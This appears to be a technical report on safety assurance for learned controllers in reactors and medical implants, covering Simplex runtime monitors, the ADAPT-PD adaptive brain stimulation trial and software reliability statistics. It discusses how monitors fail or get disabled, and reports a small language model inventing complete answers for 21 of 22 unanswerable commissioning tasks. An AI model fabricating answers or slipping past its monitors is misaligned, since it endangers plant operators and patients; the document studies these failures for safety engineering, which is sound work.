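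Such errors add up in their maps of the neutrons in the core. The team placed more than 60 gold foils around the core and measured how radioactive they became. A detailed simulation agreed with these measurements to within 6.75% on average. Because that simulation originally took two hours, the team trained a neural network on about 2,500 simulated cases to produce the same kind of map in under a second. The network differed from the simulation by 3.62% but from the foil measurements by 17.81%, so comparing it only with the simulation would have understated its error at the foils by a factor of nearly five.

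Other problems came from equipment that a simulation might leave out. The ultrasonic sensor that tracked the auxiliary rod picked up reflections from nearby objects and gave false positions until the team moved the sensor and smoothed its readings. Sending encrypted data from the reactor took about 390 milliseconds of each one-second cycle, which left about 610 milliseconds for all the calculations. Theos and colleagues conclude that checking a model on old or simulated data is not enough, and that learned models need regular checks against new readings and sometimes retraining.

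The plant also changes as its fuel is used up. In El-Genk and Schriener's simulation, after about half of the fuel's working life, one group of rods had to rise 89.9 centimetres instead of 76.9 before the chain reaction could sustain itself. A controller or safety monitor still using the original figure would be wrong by 13 centimetres.

### The Simplex design

Engineers can let an untrusted controller run a plant if a simpler, safe controller is ready to take over. This approach is called *runtime assurance*. One example is the *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a runtime monitor that chooses between them.

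The untrusted controller can be a person instead of a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a fighter pilot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an automatic system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller before the plant reaches the limit, while that controller can still prevent a violation. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the *recoverable* states as those from which the safe controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on. A common switching rule shrinks this set by a margin that depends on how fast the plant can change and how often the monitor checks it.

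Suppose a vessel must never exceed 600 °C. The monitor reads a thermometer every 0.5 seconds, and the reading may be wrong by 1.5 °C. At worst, the learned controller can make the temperature rise by 2 °C per second. When the monitor switches, the cooling valve takes 3 seconds to respond. The rate of rise then falls by 0.5 °C per second every second until the temperature stops climbing. The margin is

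$$m = r(\Delta t + d) + \frac{r^2}{2a} + \varepsilon = 2(0.5 + 3) + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 0.5} + 1.5 = 12.5\ \text{°C}$$

where $r$ is the rate of rise, $\Delta t$ the time between checks, $d$ the valve's delay, $a$ the slowing after the valve opens and $\varepsilon$ the thermometer's error. The monitor has to switch at a reading of 587.5 °C.

In the worst case, the thermometer reads just under 587.5 °C when the true temperature is 589 °C. The vessel reaches 590 °C before the next check and 596 °C before the valve responds, then climbs another 4 degrees and stops exactly at the limit. If one assumption is wrong, the same monitor switches too late:

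| What differs from the assumptions | Highest temperature |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 °C |
| The valve takes 5 seconds to respond | 604 °C |
| The thermometer reads 6 °C too low | 604.5 °C |
| The temperature can rise by 3 °C per second | 608.5 °C |

Calculating the margin requires no information about the network inside the learned controller, not even its size, as long as the controller can't heat the vessel faster than 2 °C per second. This makes the design attractive for controllers too complex to verify directly.

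Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, used checks while the system runs instead of requiring proof in advance that the backup controller is safe. The backup controller supplies a sequence of commands, and the system checks that this sequence would keep the plant safe before letting the untrusted controller act. If a new sequence fails the check, the system uses the last one that passed. In their simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though they sometimes gave unsafe commands.

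In March 2026, an associate director of the PUR-1 reactor presented a semi-autonomous controller with a related safeguard designed by researchers there (Chatzidakis, 2026). The controller first uses fixed rules to restrict the available actions. A network then predicts the effect of each remaining action, and the system discards any that it predicts would break a safety limit. This check protects against a bad choice only if the prediction is right, so the system still depends on a learned model.

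### Does the model's own reliability still matter?

Even if a working monitor can stop every dangerous action, the model's reliability still affects safety, because the monitor can fail and an unreliable model needs it more often. Suppose the monitor and its backup fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. The protection then fails about once in 1,000 years if the learned controller takes the plant to the switching point once a year, but about once in 2.7 years if it does so once a day. The daily case gives roughly $4 \times 10^{-5}$ failures an hour, which is too many even for SIL 1, the least demanding safety integrity level.

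The plant also needs a safe state to return to. For a reactor this usually means shutting down, although the fuel keeps producing heat and still needs cooling. El-Genk and Schriener's design has a separate set of shutdown rods and removes the remaining heat without pumps. A waterworks has no such simple option, because closing the valves prevents an overflow but may leave a hospital without water. Switching off an implant can itself harm the patient. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge, because designers must be able to tell safe states from unsafe ones.

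The monitor's sensors are another weak point. If the monitor and the learned controller read the same faulty thermometer, the controller may overheat the vessel without triggering the monitor. Separate sensors reduce this risk but can still suffer a common-cause failure, such as a shared calibration error. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a component report "unknown" when its inputs are missing or its assumptions no longer hold. A monitor could then treat "unknown" as a reason to switch.

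Software can also check whether the readings are plausible. PUR-1's digital twin compares each measurement with a prediction and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. At the conventional 5% false-alarm rate, one check a second would produce about 180 false alarms an hour. Theos and colleagues' method can add a tolerance and count alarms over a longer period, which removes many false alarms but may delay detection of a real fault.

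A wider safety margin allows for errors in the plant model but also restricts the learned controller. In the temperature example, running the vessel at 590 °C might be more efficient, but the monitor would prevent it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) similarly argues that the guarantees of precomputed switching rules depend on the accuracy of the underlying mathematics, and that the rules can become too conservative to be useful.

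If the monitor returned control as soon as the reading fell below 587.5 °C, the learned controller might heat the vessel straight back to that point, and the valve would open and close repeatedly and wear out. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the traditional design avoids this by never returning control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a monitor that waits until the system is both safe and stable before returning control, which in this example might mean waiting for 570 °C.

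A plant that spends much of its time under the safe controller gains little from the learned one. Operators may also tire of unnecessary interruptions and raise the threshold or disable the monitor. A reliable model therefore matters for safety even with a good monitor. Proving some properties of the network can reduce how often the monitor has to act.

### A language model that proposes settings

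During *commissioning*, before a plant starts running, engineers specify in the control system what each sensor measures and whether a higher reading means more or less of that quantity. If they reverse the sign for a thermometer, the controller may add heat when the vessel is already too hot. A monitor that uses the same setting would misread the temperature in the same way.

İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, used a small language model for this task. A conventional program first tried to extract the sensor and its sign from a written requirement. If it couldn't, the language model, which had four billion parameters and ran locally, proposed an answer. A separate set of fixed rules then released the answer only if the text supported both the sensor and the sign. If something was missing, the system could ask the user one question.

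The test had 144 tasks, of which 96 had a correct answer and 48 lacked information or contained contradictions. The model received 22 of the unanswerable tasks and invented a complete answer for 21. The rules rejected all 21 of these answers. Across the whole test, the rules released 83 answers, all correct.

No errors in 83 releases is encouraging, but the true error rate could still be well above zero. If each release is independent and comes from the same kind of task, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is

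$$1 - 0.05^{1/83} \approx 3.5\%$$

At that rate, a plant with 200 sensors could have seven wrong settings. İşcan later found that the rules allowed one false release among 146 on new tasks.

The language model also contributed nothing to the final result. When İşcan replaced its proposals with blank ones, the system released the same 83 answers, because the fixed rules and the user's replies had supplied all the information. The safeguard worked so well in this test partly because it did not need the model's proposals.

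The rules relied on those replies being correct, because the text alone settled both facts in only 13 of the 96 answerable tasks. The simulated user in the main test always answered correctly, but when İşcan tried wrong answers on the remaining tasks, the rules released 169 of 431 (39%). The rules could check whether an answer was consistent with the written requirement, but not whether it matched the installed sensor. An engineer could check that by warming the sensor and watching which way the reading moves, but İşcan's test involved no hardware.

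*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model, SmolLM2, in a case study of controlling a simulated reactor. The digital twin of PUR-1 includes a language model that answers operators' questions from manuals, logs and live data. It shows the passages it used, so operators can check the answer against the source before acting on it.

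## Clinical trials of implants that adjust their own treatment

Some people with Parkinson's disease already have an implant that adjusts its own treatment. In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved *adaptive deep brain stimulation*, a feature of Medtronic's Percept stimulators, after a trial in which participants used it at home for about a year. The controller compares a brain signal with thresholds a clinician sets. Because it is not a trained network, the trial directly tests closed-loop implants in patients but provides only indirect evidence about AI.

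### How an adaptive stimulator works

The electrode that delivers the current can also record the electrical activity around it. In Parkinson's disease, this activity often includes a strong *beta rhythm* of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second, which tends to grow when symptoms worsen and shrink when medication or stimulation takes effect. *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (Little, Pogosyan and colleagues, 2014) describes an early system that used this rhythm to control stimulation in patients who had just had their electrodes implanted. Separate recording equipment tracked the rhythm, and when its strength crossed a threshold, the stimulator took a quarter of a second to raise its voltage to an effective level.

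The Percept does all of this inside the body, in one of two modes. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, explain that the *single-threshold* mode moves between a lower and an upper current in a quarter of a second, to cut short long bursts of the rhythm. The *dual-threshold* mode follows the slower changes that occur as a dose of medication takes effect and wears off. In simplified form, it sets the next current $I_{t+1}$ by the rule

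$$I_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(I_t + u,\; I_{\max}) & \text{if } b_t > \theta_{\text{high}} \\ I_t & \text{if } \theta_{\text{low}} \le b_t \le \theta_{\text{high}} \\ \max(I_t - d,\; I_{\min}) & \text{if } b_t < \theta_{\text{low}} \end{cases}$$

where $b_t$ is the strength of the rhythm, $\theta_{\text{low}}$ and $\theta_{\text{high}}$ are the thresholds, and $u$ and $d$ are small steps. The current takes about 2.5 minutes to ramp up and 5 minutes to ramp down.

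The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) lists ten main settings for the clinician, including the lower and upper current limits, $I_{\min}$ and $I_{\max}$. In the trial, the dual-threshold limits averaged 2.1 and 3.0 milliamps. If the implant misreads the signal, it can at worst hold the current at a level the clinician has already judged acceptable, or change it at the wrong time. Earlier experiments let the current fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes returned, so the clinicians in this trial set $I_{\min}$ high enough to still treat the patient. The same limits could also restrict the current set by a learned controller.

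### The design of the ADAPT-PD trial

Accounts of the trial, called ADAPT-PD, differ on whether it was randomised. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Initiative Research Leads to FDA Approval of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* calls it a randomised trial. The main paper in JAMA Neurology, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), calls it nonrandomised in its subtitle. The paper is right about the most important comparison, between adaptive and continuous stimulation, because every participant used continuous stimulation first and adaptive stimulation afterwards. Participants also knew which of these they were receiving. Only the order in which they tried the two adaptive modes was randomised, and they did not know which mode they were using.

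The paper covers 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. Fifteen left before the end of the first phase, ten of them because the implant could not record a usable signal. Clinicians then spent up to two months tuning both modes for the remaining participants. Participants skipped the evaluation of any mode that they found less effective than continuous stimulation or that caused disruptive side effects. Forty-five people took part in the evaluation, of whom 30 tried both modes for a month each and 15 tried only one.

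Participants kept a diary with an entry for every half-hour. The main measure was "good time", the time when their symptoms were under control and they had no troublesome *dyskinesia*, the involuntary movements that too much medication or stimulation can cause.

| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Participants evaluated | 35 | 40 |
| Met the target for good time | 79% | 91% |
| Met the target, counting those who rejected the mode during tuning | 64% | 79% |
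| Average change in good time | +0.6 hours a day | +1.3 hours a day |
| Average change in time with poorly controlled symptoms | −0.7 hours a day | −1.6 hours a day |
| Preferred it to their earlier continuous stimulation | 22 of 33 | 28 of 40 |
| Electrical energy delivered to the brain | −15% | −13% |
| Typical change in battery life | −4% a year | +5% a year |

### What the results support

The target was easy to meet, because a participant counted as a success if good time fell by less than two hours a day. The FDA treats a gain of one hour as clinically significant, so someone could lose nearly twice that amount and still count as a success. During its review, the FDA found that the original target made a false positive result too likely, so Medtronic's data had to meet this target instead. Nobody had chosen it in advance, which ruled out a formal statistical test.

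The average gains in dual-threshold mode are more encouraging, but they may not all be due to the adaptive controller. Participants had just been through weeks of careful programming, and they knew they were getting the new treatment. Scores on two quality-of-life questionnaires hardly changed. The BRAIN Initiative says that a four-person study, in which adaptive stimulation improved both movement and quality of life, mirrored ADAPT-PD's findings, but the quality-of-life results differed. The FDA concluded that ADAPT-PD could not establish whether adaptive stimulation works better than continuous stimulation, only that some carefully selected patients may benefit.

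Medtronic's *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA)* (2025) emphasises that 44 of the 45 participants chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, but an earlier phase had already removed people who disliked it. The FDA's figures, which include a second group of 17 people with a newer type of electrode, show that four participants later left because they preferred continuous stimulation. Doctors withdrew two more, one after a fall.

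Smaller studies are also inconclusive. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, six of eight patients chose to keep the commercial dual-threshold system and the group reported better well-being, but these patients too knew which treatment they were receiving. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* summarises a study in which adaptive and continuous stimulation were about equally helpful for people whose feet "freeze" while walking.

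Adaptive stimulation also saved less energy in ADAPT-PD than early work had suggested. Stanslaski and colleagues cite short studies in which it cut energy use by 48% to 74%, several times the saving in the trial. Reading the brain signal uses power too. The single-threshold mode reads the signal 20 times a second instead of 5, and in that mode the battery ran down slightly faster even though the brain received less current. The spiking network described earlier had the same problem on a larger scale.

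### Harms during the trial

Tuning caused most of the problems. In the FDA's data, 39 of 70 participants (56%) had at least one stimulation-related problem during set-up, compared with 4 of 85 (5%) in the earlier phase on continuous stimulation and 17 of 60 (28%) in the evaluation phase. The most common problems were worse Parkinson's symptoms, dyskinesia and tremor, as one would expect from too little or too much current. Nearly all the problems resolved, and many were minor, because investigators also counted a participant's request for reprogramming as an adverse event.

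The JAMA Neurology paper reports no serious device-related events through the long-term follow-up. During a later optional extension, one participant fell and fractured a vertebra, and the FDA's tables list both the fall and the fracture as serious and device-related. This is hard to reconcile with the FDA's overall conclusion that no severe adverse event was related to adaptive stimulation.

The trial could not show whether adaptive stimulation made falls more or less frequent, because no group stayed on continuous stimulation over the same months. Thirty-four of the 85 participants fell at least once, and investigators judged 93% of the falls unrelated to the study or the device. They may well have been right, because people with Parkinson's disease often fall.

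### A trained classifier inside an implant

Louie, Balakid and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease*, ran a trained classifier inside an implant. Their research stimulator tried to detect when the patient was swinging forward the leg opposite the stimulated side of the brain, and doubled the current during the swing. For each side of the brain, the team searched all recording sites and all frequency bands between 2.5 and 50 cycles a second for the combination that best identified a swing. In one patient the best band was 42 to 44 cycles a second, outside the usual beta range.

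The implant then used a *linear discriminant* classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and compares the total with a constant. This one had a single input, the strength $b$ of the chosen band. Its decision was therefore

$$wb > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b > \frac{c}{w}$$

for a positive weight $w$, which is just another threshold. Data guided the choice of signal, but the resulting controller is as easy to inspect as Medtronic's.

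The classifier beat chance by 18.6% on average but sometimes shortened or prolonged the extra current by mistake. In a clinic test with five patients, steps became more symmetrical. Three of them then compared two adaptive settings with continuous stimulation at home, for 8 to 10 days each, without knowing which was active. They fell less often on adaptive stimulation and had no adverse events. The blinding makes this comparison fairer than ADAPT-PD's, but three people are too few to show how well the treatment would work in others.

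More complex models have mostly run outside the body. According to *At-Home Movement State Classification Using Totally Implantable Bidirectional Cortical-Basal Ganglia Neural Interface*, decoding movement from recordings inside the skull typically relies on external computers. Smyth, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized supervised and unsupervised intracranial sleep decoding during deep brain stimulation*, trained models to identify five stages of sleep from 283 hours of brain recordings. The models were right about 80% of the time, but the study did not test whether acting on their classifications would improve sleep.

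Commercial implanted heart monitors use neural networks, but the networks run on a server. Medtronic's LINQ II, which sits under the skin of the chest, uses conventional rules to pick out suspicious stretches of heartbeat and sends them to the company's computers. There, a system called AccuRhythm uses neural networks to filter out false alarms before a clinician sees them. A mistake by AccuRhythm can hide a real problem or waste a clinician's time, but it cannot make the implant deliver the wrong treatment, because the LINQ II only monitors the heart.

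### Epilepsy and diabetes

The RNS System, made by the US company NeuroPace, has a longer record than adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease. A unit in the skull detects patterns that a clinician has selected from the patient's brain recordings, and responds with short bursts of current. In the main trial, researchers implanted the system in 191 people whose seizures drugs had failed to control, then switched stimulation on for a randomly chosen half. Over the 12-week blinded period, seizures fell by about 38% in the treated group and 17% in the other. Among those still in the study after nine years, the median reduction was 75%.

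The long-term figure has no comparison group. Patients who did badly were more likely to leave the study, and clinicians kept adjusting both drugs and detection settings. The blinded trial is much stronger evidence that stimulation helps. But it compared stimulation with no stimulation, not with the same number of bursts at fixed times, so it doesn't establish how much of the benefit comes from accurate detection. If the timing is unimportant, a better AI detector would add little.

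The largest group of closed-loop trials close to this field tests automated insulin delivery, although the equipment is worn, not implanted. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes and a controller adjusts an insulin pump, usually with PID or model-predictive control. In a six-month randomised trial of the Control-IQ system, 168 people with type 1 diabetes used either automated delivery or a sensor with a pump they adjusted themselves. Time spent in the healthy glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with automated delivery and stayed at 59% in the other group.

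A neural network has also controlled insulin in people. In 2024, researchers at the University of Virginia reported using distillation to train a network to imitate their model-predictive controller. Fifteen people used each controller for 20 hours in a supervised hotel. Their glucose stayed in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, and the network needed about a sixth of the computation. Similar glucose control with less computation would make an embedded network attractive for an implant. But 20 hours is too short to include many illnesses or sensor failures, and the participants had staff nearby and a pump they could take off.

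### Missed and needless treatment

How sensitive a detector should be depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a device estimates the probability $p$ that the patient needs treatment. If a missed treatment does harm $H_m$ and a needless one does harm $H_n$, treating is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{H_n}{H_n + H_m}$$

When an adaptive brain stimulator misses a needed treatment or delivers an unneeded one, the harm is usually small and reversible. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart out of a lethal rhythm, so a missed shock can kill within minutes. If a missed shock were 99 times as bad as a needless one, the device should fire whenever the probability of a lethal rhythm exceeds 1%.

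But a defibrillator makes this decision constantly, and needless shocks are painful and can occasionally set off a dangerous rhythm. A heart beats about 100,000 times a day. A network that judged each beat separately and wrongly called for a shock once in a million beats would shock a healthy heart about every ten days. Real devices therefore wait for a run of fast beats before they act.

Changing only the heart rate at which a defibrillator starts treatment can affect survival. The MADIT-RIT trial randomly assigned 1,500 patients to different defibrillator settings. About 20% of patients with the conventional threshold of 170 beats a minute received unnecessary treatment, compared with about 4% of those with a threshold of 200. Deaths were also roughly half as common with the higher threshold. There were only dozens of deaths, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain, but it came from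 making the rule more cautious without making it more sophisticated. A developer who replaced such a rule with a neural network would have to show that unnecessary treatment didn't rise again.

### Changing signals and the lack of a safe "off"

The signal that guides an implant can change after the clinician has set the thresholds. Louie and colleagues compared the strength of their chosen signals at different stages of the study, from before the first stimulation to the adaptive tests, and found a large shift in five of 19 comparisons. ADAPT-PD is more reassuring, since no participant left because of a lost signal once the evaluation had begun. But Cui, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, describe long-term home research as still limited.

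Drift is fairly easy to spot when an implant uses one or two thresholds. The Percept records how much of each day the rhythm spends above, between or below them, and a clinician who sees that it stays on one side can move a threshold. A network with a hundred inputs can't be adjusted so simply. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson’s disease* proposes using a learned model to predict how the rhythm will change over months, so that future implants could tune themselves. The proposal is based on recordings from four patients, and an implant that tunes itself could adjust to a faulty signal.

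Interference can cause the same sort of error much faster. In the eight-patient study of the commercial system, artefacts in the recording made the stimulator adapt wrongly. According to the FDA, if a patient has two stimulators, one may detect the other's pulses and adjust to those instead of to brain activity. ADAPT-PD excluded such patients, and the product's labelling states that clinicians should not use the adaptive feature in them.

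When adaptation goes wrong, a Percept user can press "pause" on a handheld controller, and the implant returns to a constant current that the clinician has programmed. This is a good fallback because decades of use support it. Other closed-loop devices have less to fall back on:

| Device | If it fails to treat | If it treats needlessly | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive brain stimulator | Symptoms return | Side effects such as dyskinesia | Constant stimulation |
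| Responsive epilepsy stimulator | A seizure may develop | A short burst, usually unnoticed | The patient's drugs |
| Automated insulin pump | High blood sugar | Dangerously low blood sugar | A preset rate, or injections |
| Defibrillator | Death within minutes | A painful and occasionally dangerous shock | Outside help |

Switching the device off is unsafe for most of these patients. Parkinson's patients can use constant stimulation instead, but suddenly losing all stimulation after years of treatment can be life-threatening. The pause button also works only if someone notices the problem. The FDA advises against implanting the system in patients who can't operate the controller and have nobody to help them. A learned controller would also need an automatic switch to constant stimulation.

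### What trials of this size can detect

A trial with tens or hundreds of patients can measure an average benefit and reveal common harms. ADAPT-PD showed that tuning causes temporary problems in about half of patients, but it was too small to show that dangerous failures are rare. If none of $n$ patients has a particular failure, the 95% upper limit on its probability is roughly $3/n$. With 60 patients, that limit is 5%, or up to 500 of every 10,000 people who later receive the device.

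The same reasoning works for time. If 60 people use a controller for a year without a dangerous failure, they provide about 526,000 hours of evidence, and the upper limit is

$$\frac{3}{526{,}000} \approx 5.7 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{failures an hour}$$

On the industrial safety scale, this result would reach only SIL 1. Reaching SIL 2 would take about 340 patient-years without a dangerous failure, and SIL 3 about 3,400. The calculation also does not account for common-cause failures. A software fault that appears after three years of operation could affect every implant but would not show up in a one-year trial.

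Trial results also apply most directly to the version of the implant that participants used. Everyone in ADAPT-PD had the Percept PC, but the approval also covers a rechargeable model, the Percept RC. Both models already contained the adaptive software, switched off, so clinicians can enable it in existing patients without surgery. The FDA accepted evidence that the implants' software was unchanged and that the complete system still worked as expected.

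That argument is reasonable for a short rule with every setting visible to a clinician. It would be much weaker for a retrained network, which could respond differently to the same brain signal even when running on identical software. Repeating the trial for each new version would be slow. The first ADAPT-PD participants enrolled in December 2020, more than four years before the approval.

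## Operating records, recalls and the limits of counting failures

A trial with 60 participants produces about half a million hours of device operation a year, while a fleet of 40,000 implants produces about 350 million. Records from devices in use can therefore reveal failures too rare to appear in a trial. But they include only failures that someone noticed and reported, and some of those happened in software the devices no longer run.

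### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a device fails dangerously at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it gets through $n$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that remains possible is the one for which

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

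This is the *rule of three*, which also gave the upper limits for the trial of adaptive brain stimulation. Turned around, it gives the amount of failure-free operation needed to support a claim:

| Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Device-years | Time for 40,000 implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 | 7.5 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 | 31 days |
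| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 | 8.6 years |

The last column assumes that no implant fails during the count. If one fails, the upper limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and the fleet needs 13.5 years instead of 8.6 to support the strictest claim.

A rate of one failure in a billion hours is less strict for a fleet than it sounds for a single device. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that 1,000 airliners, each with a system this reliable, would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each airliner also has many critical systems. Among 40,000 implants, the same rate would mean a dangerous failure about every three years.

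### Why testing before release falls short

The fleet reaches these numbers only by using patients as test subjects, so a maker would much rather collect the evidence beforehand. Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long that would take. Their example, from NASA's work on aircraft, is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for a single failure.

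Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A tester would almost never see such a fault, but across 40,000 implants it would appear about eight times a year.

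Butler and Finelli considered testing faster than real time, but thought that real-time systems seldom allow it. Small networks are an exception, since one with 20,000 parameters can process an input in roughly 20 microseconds on an ordinary computer. If it makes one decision a second in use, three billion hours of operation would involve about 11 trillion decisions, which a hundred computers could process in about a month.

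The main obstacles are therefore now obtaining 342,000 years of realistic brain signals and telling whether each of the 11 trillion outputs is right, rather than computing time. Simulated signals solve the shortage of recordings, but the result is then only as good as the simulator. Butler and Finelli had already warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

### Starting with more than ignorance

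The rule of three uses nothing except the record itself. A Bayesian calculation also includes what an assessor believed beforehand, perhaps because of a proof or experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini first work out the case of an assessor who knows nothing. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

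so the device has only an even chance of lasting as long again. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion more clean hours must first observe a billion.

Prior confidence raises the estimate, but the test may then contribute very little to it. In one version of their model, an assessor who expects a median of one million hours to the first failure, and then sees 1,000 hours without a failure, should now expect a median of 1,001,000 hours.

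A good development process is also weaker evidence of a product's reliability than it seems. If all $n$ products a company has made with its method were sufficiently reliable, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will be too is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, that is 92%, leaving an 8% chance that the next product misses its reliability target.

Later Bayesian work is more hopeful because it allows for the possibility that the software has no dangerous fault at all. Suppose the assessor gives this a probability $p$ and assumes the worst about the failure rate otherwise. The chance of a second clean period as long as the first is then at least

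$$\min_{0 \le x \le 1} \frac{p + (1-p)x^2}{p + (1-p)x}$$

where $x$ is the chance that a faulty version would have survived the first period. For $p = 0.5$ the result is 83%, and for $p = 0.9$ it is 97%, compared with 50% for the assessor who knows nothing. The evidence behind $p$ therefore matters a great deal. For a trained network that chooses a treatment, even $p = 0.5$ would be hard to defend, since such networks nearly always get some inputs wrong. A high value is much easier to defend for a narrow property that a verifier has proved, such as a limit on the current.

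An assessor's own doubt can outweigh an impressive claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study experts who state both a failure probability and their confidence in it. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Nothing is known about the remaining 1%, so the cautious assumption is that the system would then always fail. The overall probability of failure could be as high as

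$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0101$$

or about one in 99. Almost all of it comes from the doubt.

Others reply by questioning whether the software needs to be so reliable. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, argues that other protections stop many failures from becoming accidents, and that engineers correct a fault once it has caused a failure. If a fault causes one implant to fail and engineers quickly repair all the others, it does far less harm than its failure rate alone would suggest. But someone must recognise the first failure, and the repair must not introduce a new fault.

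The more modest British nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cite barred assessors from ever assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes about 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure, which is feasible for a shutdown system. Separate protection must then provide the rest of the reliability the plant needs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

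### When every device has the same fault

The 8.6-year calculation treats each implant's hours as separate evidence. That is reasonable for broken wires, because a break in one patient is little evidence about the wires in others. It is much less reasonable for 40,000 copies of one network, because every copy shares the network's flaws.

Consider a software fault that a particular date would trigger in every implant at once. After 8.6 years, the fleet has recorded three billion device-hours but has passed through only 75,000 hours on the calendar. The upper limit for this common-cause failure is

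$$\frac{3}{75{,}000} = 4 \times 10^{-5}\ \text{per hour}$$

or about once in three years. The same clean record that supports one independent failure in a billion hours barely constrains a failure of the whole fleet.

Such a fault can easily go undetected over many device-hours. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power on their Boeing 787s at regular intervals. Boeing had found in laboratory tests that a counter in the generators' control units overflowed after 248 days of continuous power. If all the units had started together, the aircraft could lose all its generators at once. The fault would never have appeared in a million flight hours on aircraft that crews powered down every week.

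A fault may also affect only one kind of patient. If one patient in 1,000 has an unusual brain signal, only 40 of the 40,000 implants encounter it. Those 40 account for three million hours of the record, so the upper limit on the failure rate for these patients is one per million hours, a thousand times higher than for the whole fleet.

Engineers sometimes try to avoid shared faults by having several teams write different versions of a program and combining the outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli show that the benefit depends heavily on whether the versions fail independently. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second, the system would fail about once in 93 million hours if the failures were independent. Without independence, the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in 93 hours.

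Testing the system as a whole is unlikely to show which is true. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. A tester who then assumed independence would claim a joint failure rate of $3 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder for every version, as some were for both the pruned and unpruned image classifiers. Networks trained on the same data may share even more of their failures.

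### An update restarts the count

An operating record without failures, like a trial result, applies most directly to the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

If a maker updates the network every year, each version in a fleet of 40,000 devices collects about 350 million hours of operation before it is replaced. Even if no version ever fails, the upper limit on the failure rate never falls below about $8.6 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour. With an update every three months, it stays at about $3.4 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. Unless some evidence from earlier versions still counts, the fleet cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, however long it runs.

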